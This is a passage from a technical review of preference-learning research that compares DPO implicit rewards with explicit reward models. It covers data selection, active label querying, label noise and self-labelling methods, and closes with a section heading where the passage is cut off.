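Lin and colleagues found that implicit rewards lose more accuracy than explicit ones on other datasets, while Razin and colleagues found that a change of domain doesn't hurt them more. The conflict comes partly from what counts as a different domain. Most of Lin and colleagues' datasets contain English conversations or answers to general questions, and Nectar, one of the test sets, takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. When Gemma-2B was trained on each of those two datasets separately, the explicit reward beat the implicit one on Nectar by 4.3 and 5.0 points. Nectar has similar requests with answers from other language models, which is closer to a token-level shift than to a new domain, so these losses fit Razin and colleagues' explanation.

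Other results fit it less well. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was 1.0 point better on Nectar, although both datasets consist of general chat. On summaries of Reddit posts, a different task from chat, the explicit reward was ahead by 3.5 points after training on Chatbot Arena and by 1.8 after UltraFeedback, but behind by 1.3 after HH-RLHF. The news summaries are a clearer exception, because the implicit reward did worse when the subject changed but the task and annotators stayed the same.

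Differences in how the two studies define a domain can't explain their results on mathematics and code, because both used the same benchmark. Lin and colleagues also scored their Gemma-2B models on RewardBench, whose reasoning category weights mathematics and code equally. The first row of the table averages Razin and colleagues' results for the two subjects in the same way.

| Study | Training data | Approximate number of pairs | Implicit | Explicit |
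|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 2,000 | 78% | 63% |
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 22,000 | 74% | 62% |
| Lin and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 65% | 70% |
| Lin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 100,000 or more | 72% | 83% |

The implicit reward did better in the two rows with the fewest pairs and worse in the other two. The first and last rows have opposite results although their training data come from the same source. One explanation is that an explicit reward model needs many varied comparisons before its added layer responds to correctness in mathematics and code. With 2,000 chat pairs, it may learn to score features that matter only in chat.

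The pattern is different on familiar data, where the explicit reward's lead was larger with fewer training pairs. With 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, it led by 10.6 points on unseen pairs from the same dataset. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with far more UltraFeedback pairs, it led by only 1.7 points on average. The implicit reward seems to need more pairs to reach the same accuracy on familiar kinds of output, which would make sense if each additional pair also covers more words.

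The studies differ in more than the number of pairs. Lin and colleagues used older models, a β three times as large and fewer passes through the data, and their figures for mathematics and code come from a single 2-billion-parameter model. Any of these differences could have changed which of the two rewards ranked higher.

Neither study tested models larger than 8 billion parameters, so the evidence also doesn't show how the comparison changes at larger sizes. The Tülu 2 models on RewardBench were trained on the same data at three sizes, but they are a weak substitute because they have no explicit counterparts. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised the implicit reward's overall score from 71.7% to 76.1%. On the older human-preference test sets, its score rose from 47.7% to 52.8%, so even the largest model was barely better than guessing.

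## Experiments that vary how many pairs are labelled, and which

The explicit reward model had a larger lead over the implicit one with fewer labelled pairs, but this comes from comparing two studies that also differ in other ways. A cleaner test is to train both kinds of reward model on smaller and smaller samples of the same dataset.

### From 9,000 pairs down to 1,000

Shi and colleagues ran this test on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers with separate labels for which answer is better and which is safer. For each kind of label, they had 9,000 training pairs and 2,000 evaluation pairs, and they cut the training set to as few as 1,000 pairs. They again started from GPT-2 Large and fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from a related dataset. They then trained the fine-tuned model with DPO and, separately, as an explicit reward model, with three seeds each.

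As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward outperformed the implicit one on both kinds of label. This agrees with the comparison across studies, and here both rewards used the same data and starting network. The result doesn't confirm the paper's theorem, whose lower bound on DPO's error would need more than a million pairs for a network this size.

Shi and colleagues tested only one small model from 2019, so their results leave other explanations open. They trained both rewards with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and did not tune the settings extensively. Lin and colleagues tuned each reward separately and chose a learning rate for DPO that was a fifth of the explicit reward's, so a shared rate may put DPO at a disadvantage. Models trained on fewer pairs also received fewer updates. Three passes in batches of eight make 3,375 updates with 9,000 pairs, but only 375 with 1,000. Every model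 still ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly, so none was badly undertrained, but the implicit reward may need more updates before it ranks unseen pairs well.

### What a random tenth of the labels costs

Researchers who propose a rule for choosing pairs usually compare it with random choice, and this baseline also shows how much performance drops with fewer labels. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) trained on a random tenth of each of four preference datasets and on each full dataset. They trained explicit reward models from Gemma-2-2B and tested them on RewardBench. They also trained policies with DPO from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and measured their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

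| Dataset | Pairs in the tenth | Reward model, random tenth | Reward model, all pairs | DPO policy, random tenth | DPO policy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 38,500 | 68.8% | 70.1% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| RLHFlow | 10,000 | 73.9% | 75.6% | 18.6% | 18.7% |
| Skywork | 7,700 | 71.9% | 78.1% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 6,100 | 70.2% | 73.9% | 17.5% | 18.4% |

Removing nine-tenths of the labels lowered the reward models' accuracy by between 1.3 and 6.2 points but hardly changed the policies' win rates. The win rate before DPO was 2.6%, and training on a random tenth of the labels raised it to 18.1% on average, compared with 18.3% for all the labels. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of more than a point, and the differences within each row could be due to chance.

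A team that only wants a better chatbot may therefore need far fewer labels than one that wants a reliable scorer. Malik and colleagues found that ranking accuracy had little effect on policies trained by reinforcement learning, which supports this. However, Qi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy only for explicit reward models. If the result from GPT-2 Large holds more widely, implicit rewards would lose more accuracy than these models did. Even the smallest sample in the table is twice the size of a 3,000-label dataset.

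### Selecting pairs by their implicit-reward gap

Qi and colleagues wanted to select a tenth of the pairs that would work better than a random tenth. Their method uses a model already trained with DPO (the selector) and its reference model. For every pair in the dataset, they compute the selector's implicit reward for the chosen output minus its implicit reward for the rejected one. They keep the tenth of the pairs with the smallest values and train a different model on them.

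They justify the rule by arguing that a small gap marks a pair that is hard for the selector to rank, and that DPO's gradient weight is larger for such pairs. But the rule sorts by the signed gap. If three pairs have gaps of 3.0, 0.1 and −2.0, it takes the pair at −2.0 before the borderline pair at 0.1. If the selector disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, it disagrees with the label on every pair the rule keeps. That is very likely here, since the best DPO model on RewardBench disagreed with over a fifth of the labels. The rule therefore seems to pick the pairs on which the selector most strongly contradicts the annotator, rather than borderline ones.

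The selected pairs were nevertheless better training data than random ones. Averaged over the four datasets, the reward models scored 73.7% with the selected tenth, 71.2% with a random tenth and 74.4% with all the pairs. Using all the pairs gave the best score on three of the four datasets. For DPO policies, the average win rate was 19.2% with the selected tenth, about a percentage point higher than with a random tenth or all the pairs.

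Output length explains part of the gap rule's gain over random choice. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long outputs tend to produce the most extreme gaps, and the selected outputs were longer than average. On Skywork, choosing the longest tenth of the pairs gave a reward model with 73.0% accuracy, against 71.9% for random choice and 75.9% for the gap rule. Dividing each reward by its output's length before computing the gap lowered the rule's result to 74.2%.

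Selecting pairs by gap saves computing time but not labels. The gap is the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's, so someone must label all 77,000 Skywork pairs before the rule can discard 69,000 of them. On Skywork, computing the gaps, selecting the pairs and training on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs. The selectors had also been trained on separate large preference datasets, which a team with few labels would have to get from elsewhere.

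A team can compute the size of the gap, but not its sign, before buying any labels. Sending annotators the pairs with gaps closest to zero would select undecided pairs, though, which are not the pairs that did well in these experiments. The ZIP baseline, originally designed for choosing fine-tuning examples, looks more useful for saving labels because it picks text that is hard to compress, which doesn't depend on which output won. Its reward models averaged 73.0%, only 0.7 points below the gap rule's, but its DPO policies did no better than those trained on random pairs.

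### When small-margin pairs help

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the gap rule in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by difficulty, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. The easiest pairs produced the best policy and the hardest produced the worst. Since the samples were the same size, the value of 5,000 labels depends on which pairs they belong to.

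The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure difficulty differently. Pang and colleagues use the ratings that language models gave the two outputs when the dataset was built, so outputs rated 9 and 3 form an easy pair and outputs rated 7 and 7.5 form a hard one. The gap rule measures what the selector has learned. If the selector gives a higher implicit reward to the output rated 3, Qi and colleagues would keep that easy pair among the first. DPO may well work better with clear-cut pairs that a model gets wrong and worse with near-ties, in which case both results would be right.

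Pang and colleagues also use the near-ties. Their method, MixDPO, trains with DPO on the pairs with larger rating differences, going from easy to hard. On the remaining pairs it switches to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen output, so training no longer pushes down the probability of the rejected one. They switch because of likelihood displacement, in which DPO can lower the probability of two similar outputs together. Label errors are another reason to switch. If two answers are almost equally good, imitating the wrong one does little harm, whereas DPO would lower the probability of a good answer.

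The table compares MixDPO with DPO on the full UltraFeedback dataset. In the first MixDPO row, fine-tuning replaces DPO for the 7,387 pairs with a rating difference below 0.5.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Pairs used for fine-tuning | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 0 | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
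| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The benefit is sensitive to the threshold, and most of the gain from preference training was gone once half the pairs went to fine-tuning. MixDPO also doesn't improve results on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the same model won 20.4% of comparisons after DPO and 16.6% after MixDPO. Pang and colleagues found that sorting the pairs from easy to hard improved results by itself, so the change of loss accounts for only part of the improvement.

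The experiment on Argilla-7k, a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, is closer to what a team with few labels would face. DPO lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 3.7% to 2.9%, while SimPO raised it to 7.1% and MixDPO to 9.2%. The SimPO result suggests that 7,000 pairs can be enough for a preference loss to work, even though plain DPO failed.

MixDPO requires knowing how much better one output is than the other, which a single human choice doesn't show. If annotators also rated that difference, these results are a reason to keep the ratings. They also suggest that paying annotators to settle near-ties is poor value, because a developer can fine-tune on either output.

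### Choosing which label to buy next

Active querying uses a rule to choose which unlabelled pairs to send to annotators. This can reduce the number of labels collected, which filtering a finished dataset can't do. The rule has to estimate how useful a label will be before the label is known.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, apply active preference learning to annotation with several objectives. An annotator might judge the same two answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and each judgement costs money. Their method, OGC-DPO, therefore chooses both the pair to label and the objective to judge it on.

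The rule predicts how far a label would move the policy. Let q be the policy's predicted probability that the first answer wins, which is the sigmoid of its implicit-reward margin. Let p be an estimate of the probability that an annotator would choose the first answer under one objective. The DPO gradient depends on the label, but its average over the two possible labels is proportional to q − p. The score of a query is

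|q − p| × novelty.

Suppose the policy gives the first answer a 0.6 chance of winning. If the estimated chance is 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, the differences are 0.05 and 0.5, so a harmlessness label should be much more informative. The novelty factor compares the query's gradient direction with those of earlier queries for the same objective and shrinks when they are similar. With a starting novelty of 1, a query with a difference of 0.5 scores 0.5. After four queries with the same direction and difference, another one would score 0.35.

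The estimates of p also come from implicit rewards. For each objective, Vu and colleagues add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, train them with DPO on the labels collected so far, and compute the sigmoid of the resulting margin. At the start, the policy and the estimators match their references, so p and q are both 0.5 for every pair, every score is zero, and the first batch of queries has to be random. Later, the rule still passes over any pair for which p and q are both 0.5, even though that value represents maximum uncertainty about the answer.

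The policy generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 candidate pairs per round. Vu and colleagues collected 300 labels per round for six rounds, 1,800 in total. They compared OGC-DPO with random queries and two older active methods, ActiveDPO and APO. ActiveDPO uses novelty without the difference between q and p, and APO picks pairs the model is uncertain about. The table gives the average reward of the final policies on PKU-SafeRLHF, with two objectives.

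| Model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, random choice beat both older methods, ActiveDPO and APO, with all three models. This was partly because the older methods balanced the objectives poorly; with Qwen3.5-9B, both improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness. Vu and colleagues ran the same comparison on UltraFeedback with four objectives and on HelpSteer with five. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, ActiveDPO had a lower average reward than random choice in seven, and APO did in five.

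OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine combinations, but its lead over random choice was small on datasets other than PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback with Qwen3.5-9B, for example, it averaged 80.0, while random choice averaged 79.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviations come from repeating the evaluation, and repeating the training would probably add variation. The same reward models supplied the labels and scored the final policies, so the results provide little evidence about human annotators. With GPT-4o as an independent judge on PKU-SafeRLHF, OGC-DPO's policies also beat the initial policy in 59% to 76% of comparisons and the policies trained on randomly chosen pairs in 59% to 67%.

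Vu and colleagues also measured the reward after every round, as the number of labels grew from 300 to 1,800. More labels did not reliably improve the policy. With Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward for the two older active methods stayed below that of the initial policy throughout. With Gemma-3-4B on UltraFeedback, ActiveDPO's reward fell sharply in the later rounds. These results don't isolate the effect of label count, because each round also introduced new answers from the updated policy and trained only on the newest labels.

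When Vu and colleagues excluded pairs on which the objectives disagree and used the same budget to label other pairs, average reward fell in all nine combinations. Under the formula, the excluded pairs are useful because q cannot be close to both objectives' estimates. If the helpfulness estimate is 0.8 and the harmlessness estimate is 0.2, for example, at least one of the two labels should move the policy by a fair amount.

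### Choosing whose preferences to ask about

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider people who want different things. A language model predicts every person's choice from a profile, and the team can replace only some of those predictions with real labels. Their method, WAPA, first estimates how wrong each prediction is. If the model gives the first answer a probability p̂ and a panel of three stronger models gives it an average probability μ, the estimated squared error is

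μ(1 − p̂)² + (1 − μ)p̂².

For a prediction of 0.9, the score is 0.57 if the panel average is 0.3 and 0.09 if the panel average is also 0.9. For a prediction of 0.5, it is always 0.25. WAPA therefore gives the highest scores to confident predictions that the panel contradicts, but it still gives some weight to undecided pairs. The formula equals (p̂ − μ)² + μ(1 − μ), the squared disagreement plus the panel's uncertainty. OGC-DPO's score has no equivalent of the second term.

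WAPA then multiplies this estimate by two weights. One is a fixed weight for members of a group the developer wants to favour. The other is larger when the predictions for a person are poor. In the most egalitarian setting that Ding and colleagues highlight, a query for someone with a supervision quality of 0.7 (where 1 is perfect) gets about 2.5 times the weight of the same query for someone at 0.9. After each choice, WAPA updates that person's estimated quality, so their priority falls as their labels accumulate.

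Ding and colleagues obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons, kept the model's predictions for the rest, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with DPO on the mixture. When the rule for selecting comparisons to label gave priority to a designated group and to poorly represented people, the resulting policies predicted preferences much better than policies trained on predictions alone. The mixture recovered 75% to 86% of the difference between training on predictions only and training on true labels only. This percentage includes the benefit of having any true labels, so it overstates the selection rule's contribution. But they report that the rule led to better preference prediction than querying the same number of pairs at random, or querying the pairs on which the model was least certain.

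These training experiments used simulated people whose preferences came from a synthetic role-playing dataset, and each query revealed a label already stored there. Real annotators make mistakes and change their minds. A panel of language models may also be worst at predicting the people developers know least about, in which case WAPA would underestimate the value of those people's labels.

### Minority preferences

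Choosing which people to ask is not enough to represent minority opinions if training then averages the answers. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with DPO on synthetic conversations about global issues. The chosen answers expressed each opinion as often as people in a given country held it, and the rejected answers expressed other opinions, picked at random. On test data, the implicit-reward margin rose during training when the chosen answer expressed the most common opinion, but it stayed negative and kept falling when the chosen answer expressed the least common one.

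The training sets contained between about 5,000 and 177,000 pairs, so a shortage of labels probably did not cause the minority's negative margin. Suppose 50% of people hold opinion A and 5% hold opinion M. Pairs in which A beats M are ten times as common as pairs in which M beats A, and the DPO loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds M's by ln 10, or about 2.3. The least common opinion has a lower reward than every other opinion for the same reason. DPO should therefore learn a negative margin for the minority from these data, and more labels in the same proportions would only make the estimate of −2.3 more precise.

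As with rare classes, a small β makes the policy exaggerate the imbalance, so a policy that started out neutral would almost never express opinion M. A milder form of this appeared in experiments by Yao, Cai and colleagues, where the policy's mix of opinions drifted further from the population's as DPO went on.

Their remedy separates the opinion from the answer. The model first predicts an opinion, and one part of the loss moves these predictions towards the share of the population that holds each opinion. The model then writes an answer given that opinion. DPO compares answers only under the opinion that the chosen answer expresses, so supporters of A and M no longer give contradictory labels for the same input. In their experiments, this brought the mix of opinions closer to the population's during training.

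The team must know which opinion each label reflects, and separating a small dataset by opinion again leaves few labels for each one. In the earlier example of 150 judgements from people who need short, plain answers, the model can share what it learns about grammar or accuracy across groups, but only those 150 labels show where the group differs from everyone else.

### Wrong labels in a small dataset

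A wrong label does more harm in a small dataset because there are fewer similar pairs to offset it. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong and a dataset has 31 pairs of one kind, such as polite refusals compared with blunt ones. The wrong labels will form a majority about 1% of the time. With only three such pairs, they will do so 22% of the time, and the model will then learn the opposite of what most annotators want.

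DPO can make mislabelled pairs more harmful, because it gives them a large gradient weight once the model ranks similar pairs correctly. Label smoothing helps only partly, since it assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

Selection can increase the proportion of wrong labels. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are labelled wrongly, and a selector identifies the better output 80% of the time whether or not the label is right, it will contradict 180 of the 900 correct labels and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Among these 260 pairs, 31% of the labels are wrong, compared with 10% in the whole dataset. The gap rule trains on the pairs where the selector and the label disagree most strongly.

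Qi and colleagues' results on SHP may show the effect. Their reward model scored 70.6% when trained on the tenth of the pairs with the smallest gaps, but only 62.8% when trained on the most extreme twentieth. That twentieth still contains about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback selection that gave 73.3%, so a shortage of pairs probably doesn't explain the drop. A high share of wrong labels could plausibly explain it, although the most extreme pairs may also have been unusual in other ways.

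The active-querying experiments treat every purchased label as correct. A team using human annotators can't assume this, and it may do better to spend part of its budget on relabelling some pairs. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the 260 disputed ones include 80 of the 100 mistakes, while 260 pairs chosen at random would include about 26.

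## Experiments in which the model labels the remaining data

Active querying makes better use of an annotation budget, but the team still pays for every label. Self-labelling avoids paying for more labels by using the implicit reward in place of an annotator. The team first trains a policy with DPO on its few labelled pairs. For each unlabelled input, it samples two outputs from that policy and computes their implicit rewards. It marks the output with the higher reward as chosen and the other as rejected, then runs DPO on the new pairs. It can repeat the procedure with the retrained policy.

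### One round in numbers

Suppose the team has 2,000 labelled pairs and 10,000 unlabelled inputs. The implicit rewards that Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs ranked about 65% of unseen pairs correctly. If a model with that accuracy labels the 10,000 inputs, about 3,500 of the new labels will be wrong. The combined training set will then have an error rate of about 29%, assuming the original labels are all correct.

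The team can discard pairs with small margins. The table uses invented but plausible figures to show how accuracy rises with the scorer's confidence, which is the sigmoid of the margin.

| Pairs kept | Number | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 3,500 | 65% |
| Confidence above 0.6 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 75% |
| Confidence above 0.8 | 1,000 | 150 | 85% |

If errors are random, n labels with accuracy a are worth very roughly n × (2a − 1)² perfect ones. By this estimate, the three rows are worth about 900, 1,250 and 490 perfect labels, so the middle threshold is best. In practice, training on single labels inflates the margins, and almost every pair may pass a threshold of 0.8. Keeping a fixed share of the pairs avoids this, but long outputs may dominate the selection because they tend to have the widest margins.

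Random labeling errors mostly shrink the margin that the next policy learns. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) quantifies this. If a share η of annotators prefer the first output but it wins in a share q of the labels, the optimal margin moves from log(η / (1 − η)) to log(q / (1 − q)). With η at 0.9 and 35% of labels flipped at random, q is 0.62 and the margin drops from 2.2 to 0.5, which still has the right sign. But a scorer's errors are not random. If it always scores the longer output higher, the shorter one never wins, even in pairs where 90% of annotators would pick it, and training pushes the margin in the wrong direction without limit.

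Self-labelling also adds no outside evidence about which output is better. Suppose the team draws each label at random with the probability the scorer predicts, and uses the current policy as the next reference. With enough pairs and a flexible enough model, the DPO loss is lowest when each pair's margin against the new reference equals its old margin against the original one. Measured against the original reference, every margin therefore doubles. A margin of 0.85 becomes 1.70, for example, which raises the model's confidence from 70% to 85%. All rankings stay the same, including the wrong ones. The new policy is the optimal one for the same reward with half the KL penalty.

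In this ideal case, self-labelling makes the policy follow its scores more closely but can't improve the scores. In real training, the model always labels the higher-scoring output as chosen, which widens the margins further. Shared parameters can also change rankings, for better or worse.

### Spread preference annotation

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the procedure with few labels. They took a public version of Mistral-7B, already fine-tuned on chat examples, and trained it with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. In three further rounds of their method, SPA, the model generated and labelled outputs for 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new inputs. They describe the 2,000 pairs as 3.3% of the dataset, which is correct if the dataset has 60,000 pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

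| Model | Labelled pairs | Length-adjusted | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| SPA, three rounds | 2,000 | 15.4% | 21.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-β, DPO | about 60,000 | 11.8% | 10.0% |

With 2,000 labels, SPA did better than Zephyr, which has the same base model and trained on the full dataset of 60,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because SPA also trained on fresh outputs from its own policy, while Zephyr learned from a fixed set. Training on fresh outputs usually helps, whatever the source of the labels. A fair test would give both methods the same fresh outputs and change only the labels.

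The experiment that varied the number of labels is more informative. These are length-adjusted win rates after two rounds.

| Labelled pairs (approximate) | DPO | SPA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.9% | 10.4% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 12.4% | 4.7 |
| 2,000 | 9.0% | 16.2% | 7.2 |
| 6,000 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 7.2 |

Self-labelling helped at every size but added least where labels were scarcest, presumably because a scorer trained on 500 pairs makes more mistakes. Results also depended on which pairs were sampled, with SPA reaching 16.2%, 13.8% and 16.4% on three random samples of 2,000 pairs.

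Some of the improvement on the unadjusted measure came from longer outputs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPA raised the unadjusted win rate from 25.4% after DPO to 34.8%, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 24.2% to 25.0%. For Mistral-7B, the third round raised the unadjusted rate from 19.9% to 21.1%, while the length-adjusted rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%.

### Bootstrapping and the length problem

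*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar method, DICE, at about the same time. Both starting policies, Zephyr-7B-β and a Llama-3-8B model, had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The experiment therefore shows what self-labelling can add when the first scorer was trained on many labels rather than few.

The policy wrote 16 outputs for each input, and DICE paired the highest-scoring output with the lowest-scoring one. After two rounds of 9,600 pairs each, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for Llama. Running two more rounds of DPO on the original pairs instead raised Llama to 21.0% but reduced Zephyr to 5.0%. Prompting each policy to grade its own outputs gave 14.1% for Zephyr and 21.8% for Llama.

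In the uncorrected self-labelled pairs, the chosen output was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. DICE therefore subtracts α times the output's length from the implicit reward, using the α that brings the average length difference closest to zero. Searching for this α needs no further training. For Zephyr, α = 0.023 made the chosen outputs 21 characters shorter on average than the rejected ones. The table shows Zephyr's length-adjusted win rate after one round, with and without original pairs in the mixture.

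| Length penalty α | Self-labelled pairs only | Half self-labelled, half original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.0% |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 14.9% |

Zephyr started at 12.7%, so self-labelling without the length correction added only 0.6 points. Doubling the length penalty cut the average output length by more than half and lost most of the gain. The correction also assumes that good outputs are no longer than bad ones on average. This is nearly true of UltraFeedback, but a team whose annotators value detail or brevity would need a different target.

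Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. They also warn that training can collapse if the first implicit reward is poor, and a team with 2,000 labels faces a greater risk of this than they did.

### Labelling single outputs with a threshold

Many teams have fine-tuning datasets with only one output per input. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) compare each output with a threshold instead of a second output. Their method, SSPO, uses SimPO's reward, the average log-probability per token times β. It estimates how this reward is distributed among the chosen and rejected outputs of the labelled pairs, and sets the threshold where it would misclassify the fewest of these outputs. SSPO then treats unpaired outputs above the threshold as good and those below as bad. Training begins with the labelled pairs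 and gradually gives the unpaired outputs more weight.

The labelled data were 611 UltraFeedback pairs (1%) or 6,113 (10%), and the unpaired data were 20,786 outputs from UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations. Lee and colleagues claim that SSPO with 1% of the pairs beats other methods with 10%. On AlpacaEval 2, this is true for Mistral-7B, where SSPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.7% and the best competitor's was 19.1%, but not for Llama-3-8B, where SSPO scored 14.8% and KTO scored 16.7%. When SSPO also had 10% of the pairs, it led on both models.

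It is unclear how much of this comes from correct labelling. SimPO's rewards aren't reliably comparable across inputs, so a single threshold may sort outputs by how predictable their wording is as much as by quality. The starting models had already trained on UltraChat, and the main comparison includes no model simply fine-tuned on all the unpaired outputs. In one case study, SSPO's instructions for sewing on a button follow the format of a similar UltraChat answer, but ordinary imitation could also explain this.

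A theorem in the paper guarantees a threshold that separates all the chosen outputs from all the rejected ones, but only if the two groups' average rewards are far enough apart. For 611 pairs, 95% certainty and equal standard deviations, the gap must be about nine standard deviations, and a model that already scored outputs that well would hardly need improving.

Another doubt comes from a toy experiment in which the task was to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest. In one condition, half the training labels were swapped, so together they carried no information about the right answer. SSPO trained on ten pairs labelled this way still ranked 75.7% of test pairs correctly, so something other than the labels must have helped, perhaps the unpaired data or chance.

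The same study also tested SPA on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. SPA beat DPO by 1.1 to 1.5 points, far less than in the SPA paper's own Mistral experiment. This suggests that the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up, although the two papers used different starting models.

### Log-probability ratios between two existing models

A team can also use existing models to score outputs. In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) score an output by its log-probability under a stronger model minus its log-probability under a weaker one. The implicit reward is the special case in which the stronger model was trained from the weaker one with DPO. They tested 221 pairs of models from the Mistral and Llama families on RewardBench. The score tended to be more accurate the further apart the two models were on Arena-Hard, and accuracy was near 50% when the models were about equally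 good.

They then had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 32 outputs per input, labelled them with different scorers, and trained the model with SimPO. ArmoRM, in the last row, is an explicit reward model.

| Scorer | RewardBench | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuned model over base model | 67.0 | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| DPO model over fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 39.9% | 34.6% |
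| The same, with instructions for each subject | 82.6 | 40.7% | 37.4% |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 55.2% | 30.6% |

The method needs no new human labels, but the useful scorers depend on old ones. The DPO model had learned from preference data, and the ratio between two models without preference training barely improved the policy. A team can save money this way if its annotators want roughly what the earlier annotators wanted. A ratio between two public chat models is probably a poor measure of how well a response fits an unusual house style.

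A wider gap between the two models isn't always better either. Replacing the fine-tuned model in the denominator with the weaker base model lowered the RewardBench score from 77.2 to 71.9. The subject instructions, which both models receive before the input, raised the RewardBench score by 5.4 points but the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 0.8. Xu and colleagues wrote the instructions for safety, code and mathematics, which are also RewardBench categories, so RewardBench may overstate the instructions' value.

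### Rejected outputs from a smaller model

A team doesn't need a scorer if the source of each output already shows which is better. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built pairs this way for programming. The chosen output was a GPT-4o solution that passed the unit tests, and the rejected one was another model's solution that failed at least one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, first by imitation on 75,752 problems and then with DPO on another 24,248.

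Using smaller models' failures as the rejected outputs produced better policies than using the model's own failures in all 18 code configurations, and generating them took between 0.9% and about half of the compute. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of rejected outputs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from zero to 100%. Rejected outputs from smaller models also helped in mathematics.

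The model's own failures were often nearly correct outputs to which the reference model already assigned a high probability. This fits the earlier finding that DPO does the most damage when the two outputs are similar. When Cai and colleagues picked the less likely of several failures from the same small model, the success rate was 63.1%, compared with 61.9% when they picked the more likely ones.

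Part of the gain did not depend on specific mistakes. Rejected solutions to unrelated problems outperformed gibberish by up to 1.3 points, and rejected code with its tokens shuffled outperformed it by up to 0.7. An implicit reward trained on such pairs may therefore learn to recognise a weak model's code in addition to its errors.

This approach needs a strong model for the chosen outputs and, in this experiment, an automatic check. For open-ended writing, the smaller model will sometimes give the better output. A team could estimate how often this happens by having people judge a few hundred of the pairs.

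### Who supplied the labels and who judged the results

None of the main results above rests on people's judgements of the final policies.

| Method | Preference labels behind the first scorer | Judge of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| SPA | 2,000, from GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| DICE | about 60,000, from GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large |
| SSPO | 611 or 6,113, from GPT-4 | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo |
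| Dr. SoW | Those used earlier to tune the stronger model | Language models |
| Smaller-model rejects | No scorer | Unit tests and answer checks |

The first three papers treat UltraFeedback's labels as human preferences, although GPT-4 produced them. Their experiments show that a model can extend a small sample of GPT-4's labels with results that GPT-4 models rate highly. Human labels are noisier and vary between people, so the first scorer would probably be worse with the same number of pairs. RewardBench, whose pairs people have verified, gives some evidence that strong-over-weak ratios agree with human judgement, but it tests the scorer, not the policy trained on its labels. Unit tests avoid judge bias, but only for tasks with checkable answers.

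### Errors that reinforce themselves

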